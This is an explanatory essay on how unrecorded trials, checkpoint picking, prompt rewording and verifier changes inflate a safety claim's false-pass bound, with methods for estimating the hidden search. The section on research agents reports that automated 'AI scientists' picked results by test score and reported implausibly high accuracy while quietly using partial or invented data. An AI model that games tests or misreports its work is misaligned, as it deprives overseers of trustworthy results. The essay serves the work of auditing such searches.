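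Suppose a firm's training script logs a run only when it finishes. An engineer starts 100 runs, checks the scores after an hour and stops the 60 that look poor, so the log lists only 40. All 100 should count towards the search budget, because the engineer would have finished any of the 60 that had looked promising and might have deployed it.

Prompt edits leave even fewer records. Another engineer rewords the controller's instructions 150 times in a chat window, tries each version on a few simulated shifts, and pastes the best wording into the project, so the version history shows only one prompt. Vaccaro notes that researchers often refine prompts in response to a model's output, which makes pilot work harder to distinguish from the experiment itself.

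A third engineer spends two weeks on a controller that brakes using a camera, scores 30 versions, gives up and deletes the branch. Crashes can hide the same kind of decision. If a run crashes overnight and the engineer doesn't restart it because its last score was poor, the engineer has rejected it based on its score, but the log shows only a crash.

Before the main runs, the firm also tried 100 quick controllers to see which settings were worth exploring. Most engineers would call this a pilot study and not record it in the file. Two colleagues also each used 40 runs to build a controller of their own, and the team adopted the best of the three. Each engineer kept an honest record of their own work, but the adopted controller's file leaves out the other two engineers' 80 runs.

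Finally, the training software kept the best of 20 checkpoints in each recorded run, so the 40 lines in the file represent 800 candidates. With the 420 trials above, the total is 1,220. This raises the ceiling on the risk from 0.04% to 1.2%, which is over the regulator's limit. The total may still be too low, because it counts every trial as one draw with a false-pass rate of ε, and an edit made in response to a score can count for more.

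Changing the verifier or the specification gives existing candidates another chance to pass, even though it adds no new ones. Suppose the firm's favourite controller strikes a simulated worker, and the engineers decide that the worker moved unrealistically and exclude every shift with that kind of movement. They may be right about the worker, but they would never have examined that shift if the controller had passed. Vaccaro's list includes two similar practices: changing the threshold for a valid response after seeing the results, and retrying only the responses that failed.

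If the firm can choose between two scoring rules after seeing the scores, each of the 1,220 candidates has two chances to pass. The ceiling doubles to 2.4%, provided the second rule's false-pass rate is no higher than the first's. It probably is higher if somebody relaxed the second rule to let a favourite through.

### What "a 40-point sweep" leaves out

A sweep trains and scores a system at many values of a setting. "We ran a 40-point sweep" can be true and still omit most of the search, because it doesn't count any trials developers ran to choose the range.

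Suppose the firm swept 40 learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001. If that range came from a textbook, choosing it added no selection pressure. But the firm may instead have chosen it because it scored best in the pilot study, which tried ten controllers in each of ten ranges. The pilot and the sweep together scored 140 controllers, but the firm would have swept 40 learning rates in whichever range scored best, so any of 400 points could have been deployed in the warehouse. If the average false-pass rate over those 400 points is ε, the ceiling is 0.4%, ten times the figure for the recorded sweep.

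The same applies to which settings the firm swept and which score it used to rank the results. If the best point lies at the edge of the range, an engineer will naturally extend the range and sweep again, and may record only the second sweep.

Publishing the code doesn't solve this. As Vaccaro points out, open code lets other people repeat the final experiment, but it doesn't show them the earlier versions.

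Vaccaro also demonstrates how much these choices can matter, using anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. The demonstration covered 2,430 combinations of nine language models with different system prompts, anchors, ways of presenting the anchor, questions and rules for outliers. On an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher who reported only one subset of these results could therefore conclude that language models anchor as people do, don't anchor, or anchor in reverse. The demonstration shows that a reader can't infer the size of the search from a sensible-looking final choice, though it doesn't show how often researchers exploit this freedom.

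### One project's full count

Full counts of training jobs are rare. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, examined the logs of every training job behind one of Strubell's models, which analyses the grammar of sentences. The project took 172 days and 4,789 jobs. The shortest job crashed after three minutes, the longest ran for nine days, and the average was 52 hours.

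The jobs belonged to 123 small grid searches, each trying combinations of a few settings. The searches averaged 39 jobs each, so a file containing only the last search would look much like the warehouse firm's, which has 40 runs. If those runs also came from the last of 123 searches, the ceiling on the firm's risk would be about 4.9%.

Strubell and colleagues also estimate that adapting the finished model to a new dataset takes 24 jobs. Another team that adapted it could honestly report only those 24, 0.5% of the original total, without knowing about the earlier ones.

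Strubell and colleagues studied the logs to measure cost and carbon emissions. They don't report how many of the jobs produced a score that somebody acted on, so 4,789 may be too high as a count of trials. It may also be too low, since one job can save many checkpoints. The logs cover a single project from before language models could run experiments themselves. Still, they show that a university group with about 60 graphics processors could run a search of several thousand jobs.

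Outsiders who lack such logs have to guess. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020), a budgeting guide for language models, estimated a typical full cost by assuming two configurations with ten runs each, which it called a somewhat modest upper bound. For a larger project, it assumed two or three runs of the big model and hundreds of small ones. These assumptions may be reasonable for a budget, but 4,789 runs is about 240 times as many as 20, and an assessor who guessed in the same way could be wrong by a similar factor.

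### How much compute goes into the final run

AI companies publish almost nothing about how many trials they run, but there are some estimates of their spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the cost of the final training runs behind their released models.

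| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

Most of the spending at all three companies went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. A safety file that described only the final run would leave out this spending.

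The percentages are rough. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published both analyses, took the totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, from documents they filed before listing on the stock exchange. For OpenAI, it relied on press reports about documents shown to investors, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. The final-run costs are all estimates. One MiniMax video model, which accounts for about 40% of the company's final-run spending, could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

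For every dollar OpenAI spent on final runs, it spent about nine on other R&D computing. This doesn't mean that OpenAI made ten times as many trials as it reported, or that the warehouse firm should multiply its 40 runs by ten. Those nine dollars could pay for nine more runs of the same size, 9,000 runs a thousandth of the size, or generating training data, which need not involve scoring any candidate. Denain and Wu add that spending isn't even a reliable measure of computation, since hardware tends to sit idle more often during research than during a final run.

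Dividing a search's total compute by the compute for one full training run can greatly undercount the candidates it tried. Strubell and colleagues describe an automated search for better translation models that used 979 million training steps. Training the basic model took 300,000 steps, so the search used enough compute for about 3,260 full training runs. If it had stopped each candidate after a tenth of the usual training, the same compute would have covered about 32,600 candidates.

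A high share for the final run doesn't prove that the search was small either. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can skip much of the experimentation by learning from the leaders. MiniMax's figure fits this idea and Z.ai's doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle much. If a company does save money this way, its spending doesn't include the rivals' trials it learned from.

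### Picking the best seed

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much a hidden choice of random seed improves a reported result. He used 2,047 datasets, each with a yes/no outcome to predict, and scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each dataset, he compared the best score over several seeds with the average over the same seeds.

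The models were random forests, which combine many randomised decision trees. The last column below applies the same number of trials to the warehouse firm.

| Seeds tried | Average gain in reported AUC | Ceiling on the warehouse firm's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.010% |
| 25 | 0.021 | 0.025% |
| 50 | 0.024 | 0.050% |
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.100% |

Going from five seeds to 100 roughly doubles the gain in the score but multiplies the upper bound on the risk by 20. A slightly inflated score can therefore come from a small search or a very large one, and an assessor can't tell which from the amount of inflation.

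Roth also tried logistic regression, a simpler method that gives the same model whatever the seed. All 100 seeds produced the same candidate, so the gain was zero, and a raw count of 100 would be far too high here.

The gain from seed picking shrinks as datasets grow. In a separate experiment, the best of ten seeds gained 0.137 with 50 rows of data, 0.059 with 2,000 and 0.007 with 5,000. Chance noise normally shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, which would reduce the 2,000-row gain to about 0.037 at 5,000. But the figures for 5,000 rows and above come from a different group of datasets, which may explain part of the drop. Roth's estimates also vary between experiments. In a third experiment, the best of ten seeds gained 0.045, nearly three times the figure in the table.

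Choosing the best of ten configurations by test score gained 0.053 over a random choice with 2,000 rows, and 0.039 with 10,000. Because the baseline was a random choice, Roth attributes the gain that remains at 10,000 rows to real differences between the configurations. Using the test data to decide when to stop training, a form of checkpoint choice, gained a further 0.008 on average and raised the score on 76% of datasets.

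These are all average gains in a score, so they don't show how often picking a seed would let through a rare, dangerous fault.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The clearest public case of parallel attempts comes from Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted the private variants companies were testing there, using a sample of the site's head-to-head comparisons from January to March 2025. It identified 27 from Meta in the lead-up to its Llama 4 release and ten from Google. It also found 16 Meta variants on the site's separate ranking for image tasks, bringing Meta's total to 43. The public ranking did not show how many variants a company had tried.

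The researchers, several of whom work for Cohere, a company that competes on the site, also entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different candidates for another release scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 variants and keeping the best gained about 50 points. (A summary in the same paper gives about 100 points from only ten variants, which doesn't match.)

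Arena, the organisation that runs the site, disputes much of this. It says that any company may test variants, that it published its policy in March 2024, and that the scores of the identical copies differed by no more than the expected noise. It is right about the copies, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. By Arena's calculation, picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points to the score, and this gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

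Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains the disagreement. A company that enters several variants may pick one that is better or one that was merely lucky. Arena considers the first a benefit of testing, because a benchmark should help people find the best model. To measure the effect of luck alone, it simulated 50 identical submissions and found negligible differences between their scores. Arena also objects that an earlier version of the critics' simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the critics had chosen, and that this choice determined the result.

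Arena's argument about luck is the stronger one. But its simulation used 50 identical variants, so it can't show what happens when variants differ and one of them exploits a lasting weakness in the voters. If voters consistently favoured confident answers, for example, a variant that sounded confident would keep its advantage however many new votes came in. Whether the bias from luck was 11 points or zero, 27 different variants would have had up to 27 times the chance of including one that exploits such a weakness as a single variant would, and neither side measured this effect.

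Arena said that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected another 2,000 votes after release. The extra votes address luck in the score, and readers would also learn from the label that a large search had taken place. But the losing variants stay off the list. Arena's policy, updated in September 2025 under its earlier name LMArena, still limited the ranking to generally available models.

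### Research agents and automatic records

AI systems that run experiments themselves make trials much cheaper. Horton and colleagues argue that there is little point in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make registration more necessary, because cost no longer discourages people from searching until something works.

Vaccaro is right about safety bounds, since the ceiling depends on the number of trials and not on their price. At a dollar and 30 seconds per trial, an agent could run the warehouse firm's 1,000 break-even trials in a little over eight hours for $1,000, which would use up the whole safety margin.

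An agent works through software, which can record everything the agent does. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) used such records in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* to test two open-source "AI scientists", which plan experiments, run them and write up the results. They had each system log the plan, code and scores for every trial. From each of 20 projects, they took five candidates that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and reran the system's own selection step.

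Before the change, a system called The AI Scientist v2 never chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results. Afterwards it did so 49% of the time. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%. Neither system had trained on the test data, but both had used the test scores to decide which result to report, and readers of the finished paper could not have known this.

The systems also changed the test. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported at least 97% accuracy on tasks where the researchers had deliberately mislabelled enough examples to cap an honest score at about 80% or 70%. Luo and colleagues found that it often used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and that its papers sometimes didn't mention this. They think the systems' internal feedback favours quick routes to a high score. Anyone who counted its trials against the original test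 would have been counting scores from a different test.

A log is only useful if somebody can read it. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether each of several hundred projects contained a particular fault, which half of them did. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. For selective reporting of the best test results, the logs and code raised its detection rate from 32% to 67%, but with them it also wrongly flagged 27% of the clean projects. The model dates from 2025, and a current one would probably do better. The test measured whether an auditor can spot selection, which is easier than counting the trials, and it didn't measure how many of the selected systems were unsafe.

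The verifier is the best place to keep the log. If the warehouse firm's simulator recorded every controller it scored, the log would include the edits from the chat window and the deleted camera branch as well as everything an agent tried. It would also preserve the order of the scores, which an assessor needs when later trials depend on earlier ones. But it would miss trials that an agent or an engineer scored on a private copy of the simulator or a quick approximation.

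People can also select among whole agent sessions. Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a controller, dislikes the score, rewrites the request and starts again. The agent runs and logs 40 trials in each session. The engineer is satisfied after the 25th session and files its log, which is complete and lists 40 trials. The other 24 sessions contain 960 more, which bring the total to 1,000, the firm's break-even count.

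## Estimating the trials nobody recorded

From a file that lists 40 runs, an assessor can conclude only that the firm made at least 40 trials. The standard statistical corrections don't help with unrecorded trials because, as Nikolopoulos points out, they assume that the researcher knows how many candidates there were. An assessor can look for other records of the search, or try to infer the number of trials from the winning controller or the scores the firm reported. The assessor can also skip the estimate and work out how many hidden trials would be enough to invalidate the safety claim.

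### Counting at the verifier

Every trial has to go through the verifier to get a score, so counting trials there is more complete than asking developers. Even honest developers leave out trials they have forgotten or don't think of as trials.

The assessor first gets the simulator's log for the whole project, covering every account and script that could call the simulator, and counts the distinct controllers. A fingerprint computed from each controller's file prevents a renamed copy from being counted twice. If an engineer rescored a controller on new shifts because the first score was disappointing, the assessor should count the second attempt too, since it was another chance to pass by luck.

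The next step is to compare this count with records the engineers don't write themselves. The scheduler that assigns jobs to the firm's computers lists every job that started, including those somebody stopped early. Version control, which stores successive versions of the code, may still hold abandoned designs. Bills show how much computing the firm paid for.

The earlier reconstruction had 1,220 trials for the warehouse firm, including 80 runs for two colleagues' rival controllers. If those colleagues used the same training software, each of their runs also had 20 scored checkpoints that nobody mentioned. The simulator's log would then contain 1,600 of their candidates instead of 80, which would raise the total to 2,740 and the ceiling on the risk to 2.7%. The scheduler would show only 310 jobs, because it records neither checkpoints nor the 150 prompt versions that an engineer tried in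 a chat window.

Suppose the bills show 300 hours of simulator time, and scoring a controller takes five minutes. That is enough for 3,600 scores, or 860 more than the log contains. The difference may be debugging, or somebody may have run a private copy of the simulator on rented machines. If the firm can't explain the difference, the assessor should count the extra 860 scores as trials, which brings the ceiling to 3.6%.

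Trials run on an engineer's own laptop would appear in neither the log nor the bills. Trials from before logging began are also missing. The method can overcount too, because a nightly script may score thousands of controllers that nobody looks at. To exclude those trials, the firm would have to show that no person or other script acted on the scores.

The assessor could run the verifier and never give the firm a copy. This stops anyone editing the log, but the firm still needs a simulator for development, so it will build its own. If the two simulators share a fault, the firm can search for controllers that exploit it without querying the assessor's simulator.

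### Ranking the winner against fresh draws

If the records are poor, the assessor can compare the winner with randomly drawn candidates. The firm states its search space, meaning the settings, ranges and prompt templates from which its candidates came. The assessor draws 300 new candidates at random from that space, scores them on the same shifts the firm used, and checks where the winner's original score ranks among theirs.

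Suppose the winner beats all 300. If a share q of the search space scores at least as well as the winner, the chance that none of the 300 does is (1 − q)^300. For q = 1%, this is 4.9%, so the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the winner is in the top 1%. A process that reliably produces winners in the top 1% has a selection factor of at least about 100, because it makes a 1 in 100 event nearly certain.

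A shorter search can also produce a candidate that beats all 300 fresh ones by luck. With n independent candidates, the probability of this is n/(n + 300), which is about 5% for n = 16. So at the 5% level, the result rules out only searches of fewer than 16 trials.

It also sets no upper limit on the number of candidates tried. The best of 100,000 candidates would also beat all 300, and a safety argument has to rule out a search that long.

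An upper limit is possible only if some of the fresh candidates beat the winner. If the winner was the best of n independent draws, the probability that at least three fresh candidates beat it, taking the top three places among all n + 300, is roughly (300/(n + 300))³. This falls below 5% when n exceeds about 510, so if three do beat it, the assessor can rule out longer searches, including any that reached the firm's break-even count of 1,000. If only two did, the limit would be about 1,040, slightly too high to rule out a search of 1,000. An honest firm that made 40 independent runs would have at least three fresh candidates ahead of its winner 69% of the time, so the method has a fair chance of clearing it.

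That limit is only as reliable as the stated search space. If the firm picked the best of ten ranges in a pilot study and states only that range, the fresh candidates benefit from the pilot as much as the winner does, so the winner looks ordinary and the estimate omits the tenfold selection. If the firm pads the space with settings that no engineer would use, the winner looks more exceptional than it is. The limit also assumes that the firm deployed its top scorer. A firm that tried 10,000 controllers and chose a middling one for its speed would appear to have searched very little.

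The winner's rank estimates a quantity that Yudkowsky (2008) proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* as a general measure of how strongly a process optimises. He counts the possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divides by the total number of possible outcomes, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal, so an outcome that just makes the top 1% scores about 6.6 bits. He offered this as an ideal and conceded that nobody could calculate it exactly for most real problems. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several such measures and compares outcomes with a default distribution, which plays much the same role as the base distribution here.

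These bits depend on how good the result is, not on how anyone found it, so they are not selection bits. One reader complained that the measure left out the number of trials. Another, in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, gave the example of writing ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours are the same. Only two sequences qualify, so a correct answer scores 9,999,999 bits, but a few lines of code can produce it.

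Yudkowsky replied that the task looks easy only to someone who already sees the pattern, and would be very hard for someone guessing at random. This is a reasonable defence of his measure, but it also means that an assessor can't use it to count trials. An engineer who works out the right braking distance from mass and friction may land in the top millionth of the search space at the first attempt. That result scores 20 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, even though the verifier's errors did not contribute to it. A safety bound depends on what a later commenter called "effort", which is determined by how the searcher works, rather than "power", which an observer can see in the outcome.

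### The drop on a retest

In principle, an assessor can also use the winner's curse to estimate the number of trials, because the selected candidate's score tends to drop further on new shifts when it was chosen from more candidates.

Suppose each score is a controller's true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. The best of n candidates scores about m_n·σ_total above average, where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal scores and σ_total is the standard deviation of the scores. Noise supplies a share σ_noise²/σ_total² of the variance, and on average it supplies the same share of the winner's lead. The expected drop on a fresh test is therefore

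m_n·σ_noise²/σ_total.

To use this, the assessor scores a few dozen ordinary controllers twice, on separate batches of shifts. The variance of the differences between the two scores is twice the noise variance, and the spread of the scores within one batch gives σ_total. The assessor then runs the winner on a large number of new shifts, measures how far its score drops, and solves for m_n and n.

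If true quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, σ_total is 1.41. A drop of 1.77 then gives an m_n of 2.5, which corresponds to about 100 trials. An assessor who ignored differences in true quality between controllers would take m_n to be 1.77 and infer only 16 trials.

The expected drop grows very slowly with n. It is 1.77 for a search of 100 trials and only 2.29 for a search of 1,000. For a search of 100, the drop in any one project has a standard deviation of 0.77, even if the retest is long enough to add no noise. A drop one standard deviation below 1.77 would give an estimate of eight trials, and a drop one standard deviation above it would give an estimate of more than 3,000. Averaging the drops from 25 similar projects would narrow this range to between about 55 and 185, but few firms have that many similar projects.

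Correlated trials make the method underestimate the risk of a false pass. The method finds the number of independent trials with the same expected best score. For the 1,000 similar prompt edits, that number was 12, but the chance of a false pass was as high as for 143 independent trials. Nikolopoulos calculates the same kind of gap, between a winning strategy's original score and its score on later data, but uses it to judge how inflated the original result is, which is a more sensible use than counting trials.

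The method also can't detect a controller that exploits a fixed error in the verifier, such as the simulated floor's excessive grip, because the controller's score holds up on new shifts. The formula treats any score that new shifts reproduce as true quality, even if the score depends on the simulator's faults. A small drop is therefore not evidence that a firm tried few controllers. A firm could try 100,000, find one that depends on the extra grip, and see almost no drop. A longer original test also makes the drop smaller by reducing noise. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the expected drop after an ordinary search of 100 trials is only 0.025.

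Retesting on a real floor would reveal the exploit, but the assessor would then have direct evidence that the controller is dangerous and would hardly need the count.

Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, describe a large real example from finance, in which McLean and Pontiff retested 97 published signals for predicting which shares will do well. Average returns fell by 26% between the end of the original data and publication. Chen and Zimmermann treat this as an upper limit on the effect of selection, because investors may have started trading on the signals in the meantime. Even with 97 signals, they put the range of uncertainty at roughly 0% to 46%.

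### Working back from what people published

Finance researchers have also tried to estimate the number of unreported tests from published results. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, collected 316 "factors", variables that supposedly explain why some shares earn more than others. Each came with a t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Researchers customarily accept a result when its t-statistic exceeds 1.96.

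Harvey and colleagues assumed they could see every test with a t-statistic above 2.57, and ignored weaker results because journals often reject them. They fitted an exponential curve to the 238 factors above that line, which gave a mean t-statistic of 2.07 for all tests tried. Under this curve, 71.1% of tests fall below 2.57, so the 238 visible results are the remaining 28.9% of a total of 824.

The estimated total varies more than sevenfold with the assumptions. Fitting the curve to all results above 1.96 gives 713 tests. If the list contains only half of the results above 2.57, the estimate is about 1,650. A second model that allows correlated factors gives between 1,297 and 5,392, depending on the correlation and on how many borderline results are missing.

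This uncertainty mattered little for their main purpose of setting a stricter threshold. They recommended requiring a t-statistic above 3.0 for a new factor. Doubling the estimated number of tests from 817 to 1,646 raised even their strictest threshold only from 4.01 to 4.17. A safety bound is much more sensitive to this uncertainty, because doubling the number of trials doubles the ceiling on the risk.

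The warehouse firm could be in a similar position if its engineers filed only the runs that scored above 60 points. Suppose the 40 filed runs average 80. An exponential curve fitted to their scores has a mean of 20 (the average minus the cutoff), which implies that 95% of runs fell below 60 and that there were about 800 in all. But with only 40 runs, the estimated mean has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Shifting the mean by one standard error changes the total to about 530 or 1,400, which are on either side of the break-even count. The estimate also assumes that the curve has the right shape below 60, where the assessor has no data.

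*Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?* (Chen, 2022) presents the most damaging criticism of attempts to count trials. Chen shows that the share of false factors among all those tried could be anywhere from zero to two-thirds with almost no change in the results that journals reliably publish. When he refitted his model to resampled data, the 90% interval for this share ran from 0% to 70%. The threshold needed to keep false discoveries to 5% ran from 0 to 3.0, so he could not tell from the data whether to raise, keep or lower the customary threshold.

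Other critics dispute how much the hidden tests matter. Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, corrected the returns of 156 published strategies for selection and found that this reduced them by only 12%. Using statistics that Harvey and colleagues had recommended, they calculated that a threshold of 1.8 was enough for signals that could survive journal review. In their 2022 review, they also disagree with Harvey and colleagues' claim that most findings in financial economics are likely false. They argue that the claim confuses missing a stricter threshold with being false, and that Harvey and colleagues' own estimates imply that fewer than 10% of the findings are false.

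The critics seem to be right about the published factors, and they don't need to know how many tests went unpublished, because the strength of the published results mostly settles their question. Chen makes this point himself. His data reveal little about the unpublished tests, but they show with 95% confidence that at most 22% of published factors are false. A warehouse assessor has a harder problem, because the firm publishes only the winner and the bound depends directly on how many other trials it ran.

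Chen mentions that researchers can avoid missing tests by having an algorithm generate a complete set of factors and testing them all. This resembles drawing fresh candidates and has a similar drawback. Experts should find true factors more often than a simple algorithm does, so the algorithm's share of false factors is only an upper bound on the experts' share.

### How many hidden trials would break the claim

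The alternative to estimating the number of hidden trials is to report the break-even count, the number of trials at which the bound reaches the tolerated risk, and ask whether the developer could plausibly have run that many. For the warehouse firm, the break-even count is 1,000. Since 40 trials are on file, another 960 would have to be unlogged.

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal made this kind of argument popular in 1979 with what became known as the fail-safe N. He was worried that journals print the significant studies and the rest stay in researchers' file drawers. Suppose k published studies have z-scores (results in units of standard error) that add up to S. Their combined z-score is S/√k. If N hidden studies average zero, the combined score falls to S/√(k + N), which reaches the usual one-sided threshold of 1.645 when

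N = S²/2.706 − k.

Ten studies with a z-score of 2 each give an N of 138. Rosenthal suggested treating a result as robust if N exceeds 5k + 10, which is 60 for ten studies, so this result passes comfortably.

Statisticians have heavily criticised the fail-safe N. Iyengar and Greenhouse objected in 1988 that the hidden studies would not average zero. If there is no real effect and journals publish only the studies with significantly positive results, the unpublished ones have an average z-score of about −0.11. In the example, only 59 hidden studies would then overturn the result, just below Rosenthal's threshold of 5k + 10. That threshold also has no derivation, and because N concerns only whether an effect is significant, a large literature on a trivial effect can have a large N. Betsy Becker reviewed the method in 2005 and recommended abandoning it.

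The first objection also applies to the break-even count, because the figure of 1,000 assumes that a hidden trial is no more likely to be a false pass than a draw from the base distribution. Trials that developers adjusted using earlier scores can be far more likely to be false passes. The count also depends on ε, the firm's estimate of the false-pass rate. If the true rate is three times ε, the break-even count falls to 333.

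Whether a count is plausible depends on the field and on the resources each trial takes. *Backtesting* gives the example of a trading strategy whose result would occur by luck eight times in 10,000. If 200 strategies were tested, the chance of seeing a result that good by luck rises to 15%. An investor doesn't need to know the exact count, because the result is no longer significant at the 5% level after about 64 tests. Investors familiar with how such strategies are designed will find 64 tests very plausible.

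Chen and Zimmermann use the same reasoning to defend the published factors. About 16,000 worthless signals would produce one t-statistic above 4 by luck, and 74 of the 207 signals in their collection are above 4. Getting all 74 by luck would therefore take more than a million attempts. They also cite Yan and Zheng, who used a computer to generate 18,113 strategies from accounting data. About one of these should have scored above 4 by luck, but 1,522 did. The argument is convincing here because luck would require an implausibly large number of hidden tests.

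A thousand trials is plausible. The language project that logged 4,789 jobs in 172 days would have run 960 in about five weeks, and a research agent with quick trials could run that many overnight. If the firm had a verifier with an ε of 1 in 10 million, the break-even count would be 100,000. No team could reach that by hand, but an agent that takes 30 seconds per trial could reach it in 35 days.

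An assessor therefore does better to check the break-even count against records than to rely on a feeling that 960 hidden trials is a lot. Suppose the simulator's log shows 300 trials, all independent. To exhaust its margin, the firm would need to have run another 700 outside the log, which would take about 58 hours of simulator time at five minutes each. The assessor can look for those hours in the bills.

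## Putting the count into a safety argument

Once an assessor has a figure for the size of the search, the firm's safety claim has to state it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and AI companies have begun to write them. The part of the warehouse firm's safety case that relies on the simulator needs four premises:

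- P1: The firm has specified a base distribution, and its false-pass rate is at most ε.
- P2: Every candidate came from that distribution, or the firm has added bits for each departure from it.
- P3: The whole search, unlogged trials included, used at most B selection bits.
- P4: Nobody chose the verifier or the specification after seeing scores, or the firm has added bits for that choice too.

If all four are true, the probability of deploying a false pass is at most 2^B·ε, where ε is the single-draw bound and 2^B is the largest selection factor that B bits allow.

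### The complete ledger

The firm's file lists 40 runs, which gives 5.3 bits and a bound of 0.04%. Suppose the simulator's log and the computing bills indicate 400 trials in all, including scored checkpoints. Suppose also that the engineers brought nothing from earlier projects, since anything they brought would need its own entry. The total is then 8.6 bits and the bound is 0.4%, still within the regulator's limit of 1%.

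But before building those controllers, the engineers used the simulator to answer three yes/no questions, such as whether late braking scored better than early braking, and planned the search around the answers. There were eight possible combinations of answers, and each would have led to a different set of 400 controllers. The firm could therefore have deployed any of 3,200 controllers. If their average false-pass rate is ε, the bound is 3.2%.

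| Entry | Effect on the bound | Total bits | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single draw | none | 0 | 0.001% |
| 40 recorded runs | × 40 | 5.3 | 0.04% |
| Unlogged trials (400 in all) | × 10 | 8.6 | 0.4% |
| Three yes/no answers | × 8 | 11.6 | 3.2% |
| Final check that stops 49 of 50 false passes | ÷ 50 | 6.0 | 0.064% |

With the three answers included, the break-even count falls from 1,000 trials to 125. The firm would be within the limit without a final check only if its estimate of 400 were more than three times the true count.

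The timing of the answers also matters. If the engineers had instead asked one question after each of the first three batches of 100 controllers, they could have reached only 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 controllers. The bound would then be 1.5%, which is better but still too high.

### A sealed final check

The firm can't undo its search, but it can add a final check that no engineer has ever used. Suppose an assessor drives the chosen robot around a real warehouse floor with dummies in place of workers, and this check rejects 49 of every 50 unsafe controllers that passed in the simulator. The bound then falls from 3.2% to 0.064%, or about 6 in 10,000, which is the same bound as for 64 independent trials with no final check.

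Dividing by 50 is valid only if the final check doesn't miss the same problems as the simulator. Dalrymple and colleagues give the general rule that if two redundant components each fail at most 1 time in n, and their failures are independent, both fail at most 1 time in n². Their examples include a car that detects objects with laser, camera and radar. The rule wouldn't apply to two simulators with the same generous floor, because they would fail together.

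Even a small overlap can raise the bound sharply. Suppose 10% of the simulator's false passes exploit a fault that the final check shares. If the check stops none of these and 49 in 50 of the rest, the bound is 0.38%, six times what it would be with no overlap. With a 30% overlap, the bound is just over the regulator's limit.

The firm therefore has to measure the 49 in 50 on unsafe controllers that the simulator has already wrongly passed. A check could stop 49 in 50 of all unsafe controllers merely because most of them are crude. To show the figure by counting, with 95% confidence, the firm would need about 150 of these false passes, and the final check would have to stop every one. Finding 150 by random draws would take about 15 million controllers, so somebody would have to look for them deliberately.

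AI agents could look for controllers that exploit the warehouse simulator. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a similar approach, in which auditor agents use considerable computing power to find ways a model might misbehave, adapting each attempt to the last response. The controllers found this way wouldn't be a random sample of false passes, so the measured rate would still need some margin. There is plenty, because a final check that stopped only 7 in 10 false passes would bring the bound down to 0.96%.

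If the chosen controller fails the final check, the firm can submit its second choice without raising the bound, because the 3,200 possibilities already include that controller. Rerunning the check on the same controller does raise the bound, because it gives an unsafe controller another chance to pass. If the engineers use the failure to redesign the controller, the final check becomes part of the search. A second search of the same size would double the bound to 0.13%. A detailed report of what went wrong could raise it much further, so the assessor should return only "pass" or "fail".

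A firm with a good final check may still need a ledger. Without any limit on the search, the assessor has to assume that it ended on a false pass. A check that misses 1 in 50 false passes then leaves a risk of 2%, twice what the regulator allows. A check that missed fewer than 1 in 100, whichever false pass the search turned up, would be enough without a count. A firm that can build such a check should probably spend its effort on that.

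It also has to confirm that the check stayed sealed, because leaks can be accidental. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* covers a case where OpenAI's automated graders scored models' written reasoning during training, although the company had meant to keep that reasoning out of the reward.

### Measuring a very small ε

All these figures depend on an ε of 1 in 100,000, which is the hardest number in the argument to defend. Establishing it by counting alone would take about 300,000 draws without a false pass.

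Even simple counts tend to be weaker evidence than they look. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a driverless car covers a million miles without a human intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles in the same conditions. "Probably" is fair, but a car with a failure rate of exactly one in a million miles would still have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. They also warn that conditions can change, for instance if human drivers become more aggressive around driverless cars.

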